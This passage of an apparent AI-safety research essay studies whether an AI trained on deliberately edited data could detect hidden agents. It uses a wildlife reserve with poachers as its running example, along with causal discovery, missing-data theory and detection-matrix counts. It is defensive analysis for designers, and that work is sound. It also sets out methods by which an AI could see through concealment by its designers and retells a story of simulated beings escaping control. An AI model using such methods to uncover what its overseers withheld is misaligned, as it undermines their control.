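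A real learner can be much slower in the worst case. Besides its planted blind spot, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* gives a general bound for a predictor whose average loss is η bits above the ideal. In an environment of complexity K, the bound allows an additional loss proportional to η × 2ᴷ, which is too large to guarantee anything at K = 100. But averaged over all environments according to their prior weights, the extra squared error is at most about 0.7η. K/D is therefore a sensible break-even point to plan around for a good learner, and a designer should treat any delay beyond it as luck.

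The same work shows that the bound improves for a family of environments if more of the training data comes from that family. A model trained on many worlds with hidden intruders has a stronger guarantee of predicting well in a new one with poachers, even if none of those worlds contained poachers.

### More herds, more evidence

The gap grows quickly with the number of records the agents affect. For the figures below, we assume that every herd reacts to poachers the same way and that the permitted models treat all herds as independent.

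| Herds | Pairs of herds | Evidence gap D (bits a night) | Nights to break even at K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 2 | 1 | 0.00115 | 87,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0034 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0107 | 9,300 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.044 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 2.0 | about 50 |

For small numbers of herds, D is close to 0.00115 times the number of pairs. Ten herds have 45 pairs, so this approximation gives 0.052 bits. The exact figure is 0.044, because the pairs overlap and partly repeat each other's evidence. With very many herds, one night's pattern is almost enough to tell whether poachers came, and each further herd adds about 0.029 bits.

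The strength of the effect matters even more. Halving it, so that herds flee with probability 0.55 or 0.45, cuts the two-herd gap to a sixteenth and raises break-even to 1.4 million nights. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the gap would be 0.32 bits and break-even would take about 310 nights.

Nerve cells are a real example of weak links adding up. Schneidman, Berry and colleagues, in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina while it viewed films of natural scenes. For most pairs, treating the cells as independent was accurate to within a few percent, so someone who checked the cells two at a time would have concluded that there was little to find. The same assumption failed badly for the whole group. Ten cells fired within the same fiftieth of a second several times a minute, when independent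 cells would have done so once in three weeks.

The study also points to a way of shrinking the gap. A model that allowed only links between pairs of cells captured about 90% of the total correlation in groups of ten, without representing the film shown to the retina. A designer could similarly allow direct links between herds while still forbidding a hidden cause. For the ten herds in the table, the best model of this kind leaves a gap of only 0.0006 bits per night. If a hidden cause takes 100 more bits to describe than the links, it would need about 170,000 nights of data to overtake that model. Allowing links therefore helps stop the AI from positing an intruder, but it doesn't keep the AI's forecasts from showing that the herds flee together.

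### Three frames of a falling apple

People disagree about how much a superintelligence could infer from very little data. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines an Earth of unusually intelligent people who see stars begin to flicker, one bit per second. Over six weeks they receive 4,194,304 bits, which turn out to be a picture of a scene from another universe. They study the pattern for years, and when a second picture arrives ten years later, one of their two leading theories fits it almost at once. Eventually they identify the senders as rather slow-witted aliens who are running our universe as a simulation, and escape their control. Their reconstruction passes through every grade in the previous section.

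Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit to what it could infer, but argues that this limit is far above anything humans achieve. A single bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit that is uncorrelated with something carries no information about it.

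In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that the apple claim is wrong or at least misleading. An AI would learn a lot from the first few frames, such as that objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate, but later frames would mostly repeat the same information. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against masses attracting each other. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the AI would have to assume an object outside the picture about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. A constant downward push fits the video just as well and is much simpler.

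Counting raw bits favours Yudkowsky. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains 7.4 million bits, which is ample room to single out one physical theory among an enormous number. But K/D depends on how differently the competing theories predict those bits, and here they hardly differ. By titotal's figures, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds that moves each apple by roughly a nanometre. (titotal gives a tenth of this, apparently from a slip in dividing by the mass, which does not affect the argument.)

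If the webcam locates an apple to within about a millimetre, with bell-shaped errors, the evidence gap between attraction and no attraction is around 10⁻¹² bits per ten-second clip. At K = 100, breaking even would take about 30 million years of video, even in still air. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times as hard as the attraction between apples does, and titotal notes that air flowing around two neighbouring apples might draw them together slightly. If that effect were as strong as gravity's, the gap between the two explanations would be zero.

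So titotal is right that three frames could not make general relativity probable. The people in the story do well because their data, unlike a webcam's, come from a message that aliens composed, and nearly all of the message's structure reflects the world it depicts. The physicist Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between ordinary objects, but he used a 160-kilogram ball and a torsion balance shielded from draughts to make the effect large enough to record. An AI that can run its own experiments can raise D in the same way, so titotal's argument is much less reassuring about such an AI.

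K/D is an estimate of when the evidence makes a hypothesis the favourite, so it does not apply to Yudkowsky's weaker claim that the AI would have general relativity under consideration. A learner may think of a hypothesis much earlier, as Solomonoff induction does with every computable theory. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses Einstein's theory to argue that compressing data cannot account for discoveries made when observations are scarce, and that present AI cannot generate new explanations in this way. Whether or not the second point is right, Einstein's example shows that someone can propose a theory long before the data require it.

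A large K/D therefore protects against blackmail and coerced explanations, which depend on what the AI believes, but not against mindcrime. Yudkowsky remarks in the same story that Solomonoff induction, taken literally, would create every computable sentient being inside its calculations, even with no evidence for any of them.

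## Finding anomalies and gaps that show something is missing

A learner can detect that its model leaves something out long before the evidence favours any particular explanation. It can look for correlations with no known cause, errors that recur in the same place, and gaps where it expects records. An auditor can run the same checks on an AI's data to find out what a capable learner would notice.

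### Correlations without a known cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry on the common-cause principle gives the example of two geysers about a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals, but usually at almost the same time. Most people would suspect a common source. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this suspicion into a rule in a book published in 1956, after his death.

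The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the rule in full. If events A and B occur together more often than chance would produce, so that p(A and B) > p(A) p(B), then A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the last case C has to meet four conditions:

- p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) p(B | C)
- p(A and B | not C) = p(A | not C) p(B | not C)
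- p(A | C) > p(A | not C)
- p(B | C) > p(B | not C)

The first two conditions describe conditional independence, which Reichenbach called screening off. The other two mean that C makes each event more likely. Together the four mathematically imply the correlation, so a C that meets them all, as poachers in the reserve do, explains it.

Reichenbach's own example was a touring theatre company whose two leading actors often fall ill on the same night. With the encyclopedia's figures, each is ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with the 2.9% expected by chance. This happens because they eat at the same restaurants and share bad food on one night in ten. But when both are ill, there is only about an 88% chance that the food was bad. The principle therefore supports inferring that a common cause exists, but not that it operated on a given night. In the reserve, poachers are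 present on 69% of the nights when both herds flee, so a learner could be sure that a hidden cause exists and still be wrong about almost a third of those nights if it assumed poachers were present every time.

Some correlations need no common cause. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they are correlated. The philosopher Elliott Sober offered this as a counterexample to the common cause principle. The usual reply is that successive years are not independent samples, so the figures do not estimate a stable probability. A learner can likewise mistakenly infer a common cause from two rising columns in the reserve's accounts, and it would do better to compare their nightly changes. Fixed totals also produce correlations. If 200 zebra divide themselves between two valleys, a high count in one means a low count in the other, whether or not anything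 disturbs them.

A correlation that remains after the learner has added a hidden cause can also show that the hidden cause is too simple. For example, if poachers sometimes come alone and sometimes in gangs, a hidden cause with only two states generally won't explain all of the correlation between the herds.

### Four records and one hidden cause

With only two herds, one herd may simply be startling the other. Four records allow a sharper test, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 Spearman found that pupils' marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics were all correlated, and proposed that a single general intelligence lay behind them. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*, explain what such a theory predicts. If four quantities each depend linearly on one hidden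 variable and have no other connection, then

r₁₂ r₃₄ = r₁₃ r₂₄ = r₁₄ r₂₃,

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second quantities, and so on. This is the tetrad constraint.

A recorded quantity's loading is its correlation with the hidden variable. Suppose the four loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation between any two recorded quantities is the product of their loadings.

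| Pairing | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0.72 and 0.42 | 0.3024 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.63 and 0.48 | 0.3024 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 0.54 and 0.56 | 0.3024 |

The products agree because each contains all four loadings exactly once.

A direct link between records 1 and 2 breaks the equality. If the link raises their correlation from 0.72 to 0.82, the first product becomes 0.3444 while the other two stay at 0.3024. A second hidden cause can also break the equality. If one cause affects records 1 and 2, another affects records 3 and 4, and the two causes correlate at 0.5, the first product is still 0.3024 but the other two fall to 0.0756. In both cases the other two products still equal each other, so the pattern does not show which explanation is right.

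Passing the test also doesn't prove that there is only one hidden cause. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), all three products still agree if one hidden cause affects three of the records and a different one affects the fourth, however the two causes are related. Counting hidden causes therefore takes other methods. *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013) recounts that in 1931 H. B. Heywood refuted the view, held by Spearman and others, that the equality proves a single hidden factor. For example, if record 1 correlates at 0.55 with each of the others, and the others correlate at 0.25 among themselves, every product is 0.1375. But a single factor could produce these figures only if record 1's loading, its correlation with the factor, were 1.1, and no correlation can exceed 1.

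If the hidden variable's effects are not linear, the test can indicate a direct link that doesn't exist or miss one that does. In one example from Ying and colleagues, two of the four records also respond to the square of the hidden variable. With every coefficient set to 1, the products of the covariances (correlations before rescaling) are 3, 1 and 1, so a single hidden cause looks like a direct link. In another, one record changes how strongly the hidden variable affects a second record, and the products agree even though the two records are directly connected. Their generalised test first transforms two of the records so that the hidden variable affects them in the same way as a third. It gives the right result for both examples in almost all cases, but data without a single common cause can still pass it.

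Poachers who are either present or absent cannot have a curved effect, because any two points lie on a straight line. The reserve therefore satisfies the original constraint. Any two herds correlate at 0.04, so every product of two correlations is 0.0016. But these herds all react alike, and the products would also match if the herds all startled one another equally. An auditor would learn more from four records that respond differently, such as a herd, the vultures, the fuel bill and a sensor on the fence.

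### Marking hidden causes on a diagram

Fast Causal Inference, or FCI, is an algorithm that looks for hidden causes among many records at once. In outline it works as follows:

1. It draws a link between every pair of recorded quantities.
2. It removes a link if the two quantities are independent, or become independent once the values of some other records are known.
3. It looks for cases where A and C each have a link to B but not to each other. If the records that made A and C independent did not include B, it puts arrowheads at B on both links. An arrowhead at B means that B does not cause the quantity at the other end.
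4. It applies further rules to work out more of the marks, and leaves a circle wherever the data do not settle the matter.

If a link ends up with arrowheads at both ends, a hidden cause affects both quantities, as *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains. Neither quantity causes the other.

Suppose that a noisy pump near the first herd runs on random nights, and that trucks pass the second herd on other random nights. The pump predicts when the first herd flees but not when the second does, and the reverse is true of the trucks. Yet the herds' behaviour is correlated. If the first herd were startling the second, the pump would disturb the second herd indirectly, and it does not. The trucks rule out the opposite direction in the same way. FCI therefore draws a double-headed arrow between the herds, which means that something unobserved, in this case the poachers,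 affects both.

Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, point out that an algorithm that assumes nothing is hidden would instead draw an ordinary link between the two herds. They also set out FCI's own assumptions, one of which is that effects do not cancel exactly. If poachers frightened a herd but also drove off the lions that frighten it, the two effects could cancel out, and FCI would find no connection.

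Averin and colleagues think the assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the independence tests give correct answers. For example, in the reserve, a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the correlation between two herds in only about 12% of one-year records. In the other 88%, FCI would delete the link and so miss the hidden cause.

The argument from the pump requires even more data. If the herds' correlation came from the first herd startling the second, a pump that raised the first herd's chance of fleeing by 20 percentage points would raise the second's by only 0.8 points. Separating a difference that small from zero by two standard errors would take about 62,500 nights, or 171 years, with the pump running on half of them. FCI suits data with strong effects or many observations.

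FCI also has limits that more data would not remove. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) notes that FCI cannot determine how many hidden causes a group of records shares. If one recorded quantity causes another, FCI also cannot determine whether a hidden cause affects both. For example, if poachers set off an alarm and the alarm frightens the herd, FCI could draw an arrow from alarm to herd without showing that the poachers also frighten the herd directly.

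### What observation cannot settle

Some of this ambiguity comes from the data, not the algorithm. In *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024) start with the simplest case, where passively observing two quantities cannot show whether one causes the other or a hidden cause affects both. A randomised drug trial resolves the question by assigning the drug at random, which removes any link between taking the drug and a hidden cause of recovery. An AI with a drone could do something similar by frightening one herd and watching the other.

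The main question is what remains ambiguous after every possible experiment on the recorded quantities. One remaining ambiguity is whether a redundant hidden cause exists. If poachers can disturb three herds at once, a stray dog that disturbs only two of them adds no new results to those the reserve could already produce.

The data also cannot establish what influences the hidden cause. Suppose the hidden cause is poachers, who come on moonlit nights and frighten the herds. A different structure, in which moonlight affects the herds directly and has no effect on the poachers, can produce exactly the same results, even under experiment. The data therefore cannot prove that the poachers choose moonlit nights, though a learner may still prefer that explanation because it is simpler.

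Useful experiments can be simple. Ansanelli and colleagues prove that an experimenter who can intervene on any combination of quantities, but can set each one to only a single value, can distinguish all the structures that any experiment could. Their example is a researcher who may ask smokers to stop but may not ask anyone to start. By the same result, an AI that can frighten herds but not calm them can, given enough data, learn as much about which causes connect the herds as an AI that can do both.

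Passive data also contain more evidence of hidden causes than FCI uses. *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2025) sorts causal structures into classes that observation can tell apart, with the order of the recorded quantities fixed in advance. For three quantities there are 15 classes, and independence tests, the kind FCI uses, can single out ten of them. For four quantities, these tests can single out fewer than 10% of the classes. Much of the remaining information consists of inequalities that limit how strongly quantities can be correlated under a given structure.

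Suppose three herds always do the same thing, with all three fleeing on half the nights and none on the rest. A single hidden cause affecting all three could produce this, but three unrelated hidden causes, each affecting one pair of herds, could not. For herd 1 to match herd 2 every night, the cause they share would have to determine what herd 1 does, and for herd 1 to match herd 3, a different cause would have to do the same. Two unrelated causes cannot both determine a herd's behaviour unless that behaviour never changes. Every pair of herds is correlated in either case, so testing only for independence would not distinguish them. An auditor who runs FCI and finds nothing definite should not assume that a stronger learner would find nothing either.

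### Checking a model against its own simulations

A learner can discover that its hypothesis is wrong without having a rival one, by simulating data from its model and checking whether the real data look like the simulations. Bayesian statisticians call this a posterior predictive check. The learner draws values for the model's parameters in proportion to their probability given the data, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, and calculates some summary of it. It repeats this process thousands of times. If very few simulations produce a summary as extreme as that of the real data, the model is missing something.

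In the reserve, a useful summary is the number of nights on which both herds do the same thing. A model that treats the herds as unrelated predicts about 1,825 such nights over ten years (3,650 nights), give or take 30. The real figure is typically 1,898, which only about eight in 1,000 simulations from that model would reach.

Ten years of records are therefore usually enough to raise suspicion, whereas by the earlier break-even calculation, a hidden cause that started 100 bits behind would need about 237 years to become the preferred explanation. The check works sooner because it tests only whether the present model is adequate, so the complexity of a replacement doesn't count against it. A designer who wants to keep the AI from even noticing an anomaly therefore cannot rely on the break-even point.

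The result depends heavily on the choice of summary. The share of nights on which the first herd flees is 50% in both the simulations and reality, so a check using it would never fail. Trying many summaries leads to false alarms, since one in 100 unrelated summaries should fall among the most extreme 1% by chance. An auditor can avoid both problems by choosing the summaries in advance from the diagram of what the agents affect, and by confirming any surprise on new data.

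### Errors around a missing node

The location of a model's errors can also show where the missing thing is. In *Shadow networks*, Bagrow, Desu and colleagues (2013) tested this on simulated networks of 250 nodes, which could represent people passing on messages. At each time step, a node had a 1/9 chance of creating a message and a 2/9 chance of copying one from a neighbour. After 3,000 steps, the researchers took each pair of nodes that shared at least 100 messages and measured the average delay between a message appearing at one node and at the other.

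They then used an evolutionary search to find a formula that predicted these delays from the network's structure. The best formula relied mainly on the number of steps between the two nodes, and its predictions correlated with the simulated delays at 0.88. The researchers then generated new networks and hid one well-connected node in each. The hidden node passed on messages like any other, but they left it out of the network data used in the formula. Two nodes that were two steps apart, with the hidden node between them, could now look far apart, and messages would seem to travel between them too quickly.

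Hiding a node made the formula noticeably less accurate. The researchers compared each network with 100 complete ones and detected the missing node with 95% confidence in nearly 60% of cases when it was well connected, and in about 25% when it was less connected.

The errors were largest next to the gap. When the researchers removed the node with the fifth-highest number of links from each network in a set, the median error was 4.33 time steps for its neighbours and about 1.1 for nodes elsewhere. Errors for nodes two steps from the gap were no larger than for the rest, to within statistical error. Messages reached the neighbours a median of 2.1 time steps faster than the formula predicted, as the researchers had expected.

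These results probably overstate how well a learner would do if its data had always lacked the excluded agents. Bagrow and colleagues trained their formula on a complete network and knew how accurate it should be on other complete networks. An AI trained only on data from the reserve with the poachers deleted has no such standard, and its baseline for normal may already include some of the poachers' average effect.

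A clean standard is not always necessary. Maeno (2007), in *Node discovery problem for a social network*, estimates the network from the surveillance logs, then picks out the logs that would be improbable without a covert member. The method came close to the theoretical limit of accuracy on artificial networks and on a real clandestine organisation. It assumes that influence spreads from one person to several others, so it requires some knowledge of how the hidden person operates.

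### The silence of the physics journals

Removing information can leave evidence. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to read foreign physics journals. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger, and he wanted to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response and almost nothing else on nuclear fission, although physicists had published about a hundred papers on it in 1939. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

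Flyorov was right about the secrecy and the bomb, though Stalin's government did not depend on his inference because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research. The lack of fission papers was not enough evidence by itself, since many physicists had left their usual research for radar and other war work, which would also have reduced the number of papers. Flyorov also knew that fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, who had been working on it, and that a chain reaction might make a weapon. A reader without that knowledge would not have noticed anything missing from the journals.

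Deleting records can leave a much more obvious gap than this. Suppose the rangers file an incident report whenever both herds flee, and the designers delete the records of every night with a report. Each herd flees on 32% of the remaining nights, so unrelated herds would flee together on about 10.5% of them, but these herds never do. The evidence gap is now about 0.23 bits a night, some 200 times the 0.00115 bits that the poachers produced. Statisticians call this distortion selection bias. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (2013), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, show that FCI still applies to such data if the user reinterprets its output, though the output is then usually less informative.

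Blanking out entries can be just as revealing. If the designers keep every night but erase the rangers' notes whenever poachers came, the AI can tell from the blanks exactly which nights those were. With two herds, a model that ignores the blanks loses 0.058 bits a night because it misses that the herds flee more often on those nights. The break-even time at 100 bits then falls from 237 years to less than five.

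### What the data cannot show about a gap

A learner that finds a gap still has to work out what belongs in it. Statisticians call records missing at random if their absence depends only on the observed data, and missing not at random if it also depends on the missing values themselves. Deliberately censored records are usually missing not at random. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that the observed data alone cannot show which kind of missingness produced a gap.

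For example, suppose a tracking collar has records for only half the nights, and the herd fled on 40% of those recorded nights. One explanation is that someone deleted the records from nights when poachers came, and that the herd fled on 60% of those nights. Another is that the collar's battery fails at random, and the herd fled on 40% of the missing nights too. Both explanations predict the same surviving records.

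The general proof starts with any fitted model in which records are missing not at random and splits it into two factors. The first is the joint probability of the observed values and the pattern of missing records. The second is the probability of the missing values given both. The proof keeps the first factor and replaces the second with the model's distribution for the missing values given only the observed values. The new model treats the records as missing at random, and it fits equally well because only the first factor can be checked against the data.

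Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence, in which many people answered "don't know" to at least one question. The analysts wanted to estimate the share of people who would both attend and vote yes. Counting every unclear answer as a no gave 69.4%, and counting every one as a yes gave 90.4%. An earlier analysis that treated the unclear answers as missing at random gave 89.2%, while one that did not gave 78.2%. The plebiscite result, 88.5%, was closer to the first, but the survey alone could not have shown which assumption would work better. Several of the models that Molenberghs and colleagues fitted themselves reproduced the survey answers perfectly but gave widely different estimates of what the undecided people thought.

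This theorem limits what a learner can infer about the contents of a gap, but the learner can still notice that the gap has a pattern. In the example with the erased notes, the blanks and the herds' movements are both in the data, so the learner can see that they coincide. The theorem also doesn't rule out using outside knowledge to determine what the gap contained. The journals Flyorov read were equally consistent with secret research and with no research, and he decided between the two based on what he knew about physicists.

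### When a gap is informative

The absence of a record is evidence to the extent that the record would normally have been there. Suppose that one wildlife report in 50 mentions poachers. By chance, 30 reports from a reserve would never mention them 55% of the time, so the absence provides only 0.9 bits of evidence that something is unusual about the reserve or its reports. With 300 reports, the chance of no mention is about one in 430, so the absence provides 8.7 bits.

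But the word would also be missing if the reserve had no poachers. The 8.7 bits support censorship and an absence of poachers equally, so other evidence has to separate the two. The herds' movements can help because they show that something disturbs the animals. They don't show what it is, but the missing word suggests what it might be. A learner that combines both clues can get closer to identifying the poachers than it could with either alone.

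How much an AI can infer from a gap depends on what else it has learned. An AI trained only on this reserve's edited records has no basis for expecting reports to mention poachers, so it would see nothing unusual in 300 reports that don't mention them. A language model trained on text about other reserves can estimate roughly how often the subject comes up and consider some innocent reasons for its absence, such as rangers keeping quiet about poaching to protect tourism. Editing one set of records is therefore most likely to leave an informative gap when the AI has broad knowledge from other sources. Removing the subject from all of the AI's training data also removes the basis for comparison, but it reduces the AI's abilities more. Similarly, a subject's absence from an AI's own thinking is suspicious only if the AI has some reason to expect the subject to come up.

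Distant superintelligences are harder to infer from gaps in the data, because no one has observed how often civilizations arise or how many would be visible. To judge whether an empty sky is surprising, an AI would have to estimate those rates from theory, which means reasoning about the Fermi paradox and the forbidden subject.

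## Counting and locating hidden agents from visible behaviour

A learner that knows its model leaves something out can try to work out how many things are missing and which records they affect. This is the third grade of reconstruction, and physicists who study networks have developed methods for it. They use "unit" for anything whose state changes over time and affects or depends on others, such as a generator in a power grid, a nerve cell or a herd. With these methods they can count and locate unmeasured units, but cannot tell whether any of them is an agent.

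### The detection matrix

Suppose a system has *N* units and we can measure only *n* of them. Haehne, Casadiego and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Hidden Units and Network Size from Perceptible Dynamics*, showed how to find *N* from the visible units alone:

1. Start the system *M* times from different states, and measure the visible units at the same *k* moments after each start.
2. Write each run as a column of numbers, with the measurements from the first moment at the top, then those from the second, and so on. Side by side, the columns form the detection matrix, which has *kn* rows and *M* columns.
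3. Find the rank of the matrix, which is the number of columns left after discarding every column that is a combination of the others.
4. Subtract *n* from the rank to get the number of hidden units.

The method works because systems close to equilibrium behave almost linearly, so each later measurement is a weighted sum of the *N* starting values, including the hidden ones. The detection matrix is therefore T = ΘX₀, where Θ contains the weights and X₀ the starting values. Neither factor can have a rank above *N*, so the rank of T cannot exceed *N* however many runs we add. To be sure of reaching rank *N*, we need more than *N* runs (*M* > *N*) and more than *N*/*n* time points in each (*k* > *N*/*n*).

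A system of two units can be worked by hand. At each step, x₁ becomes 0.5·x₁ + x₂, and x₂ becomes 0.8·x₂. We see only x₁. In the reserve, x₁ might be a herd's agitation and x₂ the activity of poachers nearby, both measured from their usual levels. Three runs with three measurements each satisfy both conditions.

| Value of x₁ | Start (1, 0) | Start (0, 1) | Start (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
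| After one step | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| After two steps | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.55 |

The last column is the sum of the other two, which are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2. We see one unit, so one is hidden. We can see why in the runs that start at (1, 0) and (1, 1). The herd is equally agitated at the start of both, but calms down in one and becomes more agitated in the other, and nothing we have recorded explains the difference.

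If x₂ no longer influences x₁, then x₁ halves at each step, and the columns become (1, 0.5, 0.25), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0.25). The rank falls to 1 and the method finds no hidden unit, although x₂ still exists and changes.

Measurement errors keep the columns of a real matrix from being exact combinations of one another, so its rank is almost always as high as its size allows. Haehne and colleagues therefore calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction. Real units produce large values and errors produce tiny ones, so they look for the biggest drop between neighbouring values on a logarithmic scale. In a simulated network of 100 units with 30 visible, the drop came after the hundredth value, which correctly gave 70 hidden units. The estimate settled at 100 once there were more than 100 runs, and each run needed only four time points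 because 100/30 is about 3.3.

In simulated linear networks without noise, measuring about a tenth of the units was enough. The method also worked on networks of oscillators and on noisy models of biochemical reactions, though it needed more runs when there was noise. It becomes unreliable if noise dominates or very few units are visible. If all the visible units belong to one tightly connected part of the network, the estimate can be wrong, but Haehne and colleagues found that it still had the right order of magnitude.

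An AI watching a reserve cannot restart it, but it can use one long record in place of many runs. *The detection matrix as a model-agnostic tool* (2022) builds the matrix for mechanical structures from a single observation. Brovia, Zino and colleagues (2026), in *Inference of the size of nonlinear network systems from perceptible dynamics*, likewise let the user cut a long record into segments. They extend the method to strongly nonlinear systems by first grouping similar runs, since the differences between them are nearly linear.

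In simulated networks of 20 units, measuring about half the units was generally enough. When every unit interacted with every other, 10% was enough, because each unit's behaviour then reflects the whole network. Chains and rings required measuring up to 80% when the starting states varied more. A designer should therefore worry most about excluded agents whose effects spread widely, since an AI could count them from a few records.

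### What the count misses

The example with the deleted influence illustrates a general rule. *Data Based Identification and Prediction of Nonlinear and Complex Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Lai and Grebogi, 2017) points out that records of visible units contain no information about a hidden unit if they affect it but it does not affect them. Someone who watches the herds through binoculars and never disturbs them cannot be detected from their movements, however strongly those movements affect what the watcher does.

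A unit that has only indirect influence can still be detected. Suppose an organiser, x₃, never goes near the reserve but directs the poachers, so that x₂ becomes 0.8·x₂ + x₃ at each step. If only the organiser is active at the start, the herd's agitation is 0, then 0, then 1. No combination of the earlier columns gives those three numbers, so the rank rises to 3.

Like the watcher with binoculars, a distant superintelligence that only runs simulations of the AI would not be included in any count of hidden units. The AI could still infer its existence by argument.

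The method can miss hidden units that affect the visible ones. *Validity and Limitations of the Detection Matrix* (Porfiri, 2020) gives an example with three units in a line, each of which moves towards the values of its neighbours. If we see only the middle unit, the two ends affect it only through the sum of their starting values. The rank is then 2 however many runs we make, so the method reports one hidden unit instead of two. It would give the right answer if we saw either end, or if the links between the middle and the ends were unequal.

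Two gangs of poachers in the reserve also count as one if each gang's activity shrinks to 0.8 of its previous value at every step and both disturb the herd equally, because each produces the column (0, 1, 1.3). If the second gang's activity shrinks to 0.6 instead, its column is (0, 1, 1.1), and the count rises to two. If both gangs' activity shrinks to 0.8 but the herd reacts twice as strongly to the second gang, the count is still one, because (0, 2, 2.6) is a multiple of (0, 1, 1.3).

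Porfiri proves that in linear systems the rank equals the size of the observable part of the system, meaning the part whose state someone who knew the equations could work out from the visible records. The size of that part depends heavily on the network. Measuring fewer than 10% of the units was enough to find the true size of evenly connected random networks, but in a star, where every other unit is linked only to a central hub, we would have to measure all but two. Porfiri recommends caution with social and transport networks, which often have a few very well-connected members.

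A hidden quantity also has to vary between runs to be counted. For nonlinear systems, Haehne and colleagues subtract a reference run from all the others, which removes anything that starts out the same every time. When they tested 100 oscillators with three variables each but disturbed only one variable per oscillator, they counted 100 variables instead of 300. Poachers who were equally active at the start of every segment would also go uncounted.

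The rank is the number of independently varying quantities, not the number of individuals. A single poacher with a position and a direction of travel might add several to it, and ten poachers who always move together might add as few as one. An estimate of three hidden units could therefore mean one agent with several varying quantities or many agents whose behaviour is coordinated.

### Counting when behaviour is random

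Herds and poachers do not follow fixed equations. *Detecting hidden states in stochastic dynamical systems* (Succar, Boldini and Porfiri, 2024) adapts the matrix to random processes by filling it with probabilities instead of measurements, so that its rank counts the distinguishable states. In one test, three balls lie in two urns, a randomly chosen ball changes urns at each step, and a sensor detects only whether one particular urn is empty. That urn can hold zero, one, two or three balls, and given enough repeated runs, the method correctly counted these four states from the sensor's yes-or-no readings.

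Estimated probabilities always contain sampling error, which makes the rank look too high. Succar and colleagues therefore simulate the error many times and accept a singular value as real only if error alone would rarely produce it.

We can do a similar calculation for the reserve's original two herds by arranging the probabilities of what they do on a given night in a table:

| | Second herd flees | Second herd stays |
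|---|---|---|
| First herd flees | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| First herd stays | 0.24 | 0.26 |

If the herds were unrelated, all four entries would be 0.25 and the rank would be 1. The actual table has rank 2, so a hidden cause that fully explains the herds' behaviour needs at least two states. But the singular values are 0.5 and 0.02, and an estimate of the smaller one from a year of records is typically off by about 0.026, so a year is too short for this test, as it was for the earlier tests of correlation.

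### Finding which records a hidden unit affects

Compressive sensing is a way to solve equations that have more unknowns than measurements, provided most of the unknowns are zero. It suits networks because most units interact directly with only a few others. Wang and colleagues review an approach that models each unit's rate of change as a weighted sum of possible influences from every other unit, and looks for a solution in which most weights are zero.

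This fails for a unit with a hidden neighbour, because the unit's equation lacks a term and the algorithm compensates by spreading the missing influence over many other units. In a simulated network of 20 oscillators, the researchers hid the twentieth, which was linked to the third and seventh. From only seven measurements for every ten unknowns, they recovered the links of the other visible oscillators with small errors. But the third and seventh appeared to be linked to almost every other oscillator, and more data did not correct this. As in the simulated message networks described earlier, the errors pointed to the neighbours of the missing unit.

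Some units really do have many links, so the researchers repeated the calculation on 20 separate stretches of data to rule out that explanation. The weights for an ordinary hub stay about the same from one stretch to the next, but those for the hidden oscillator's neighbours varied widely.

Strong random disturbances at a single unit can produce the same symptoms as a hidden agent. Suppose hikers frighten one herd at random, while poachers frighten two others, one 1.5 times as strongly as the other. Subtracting 1.5 times the less affected herd's unexplained agitation from the more affected herd's cancels the poachers' contribution at every moment. No such multiple cancels the hikers' effect, because the other herds do not share it. In a test described by Wang and colleagues, an algorithm estimated this ratio along with the other weights. In a simulated network of 61 oscillators, the ratio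 for the hidden unit's two neighbours approached its true value as the data increased, but the ratio for a pair that included a separately disturbed oscillator showed no such trend. The test requires two neighbours without strong disturbances of their own, and it cannot detect an influence weaker than the background noise.

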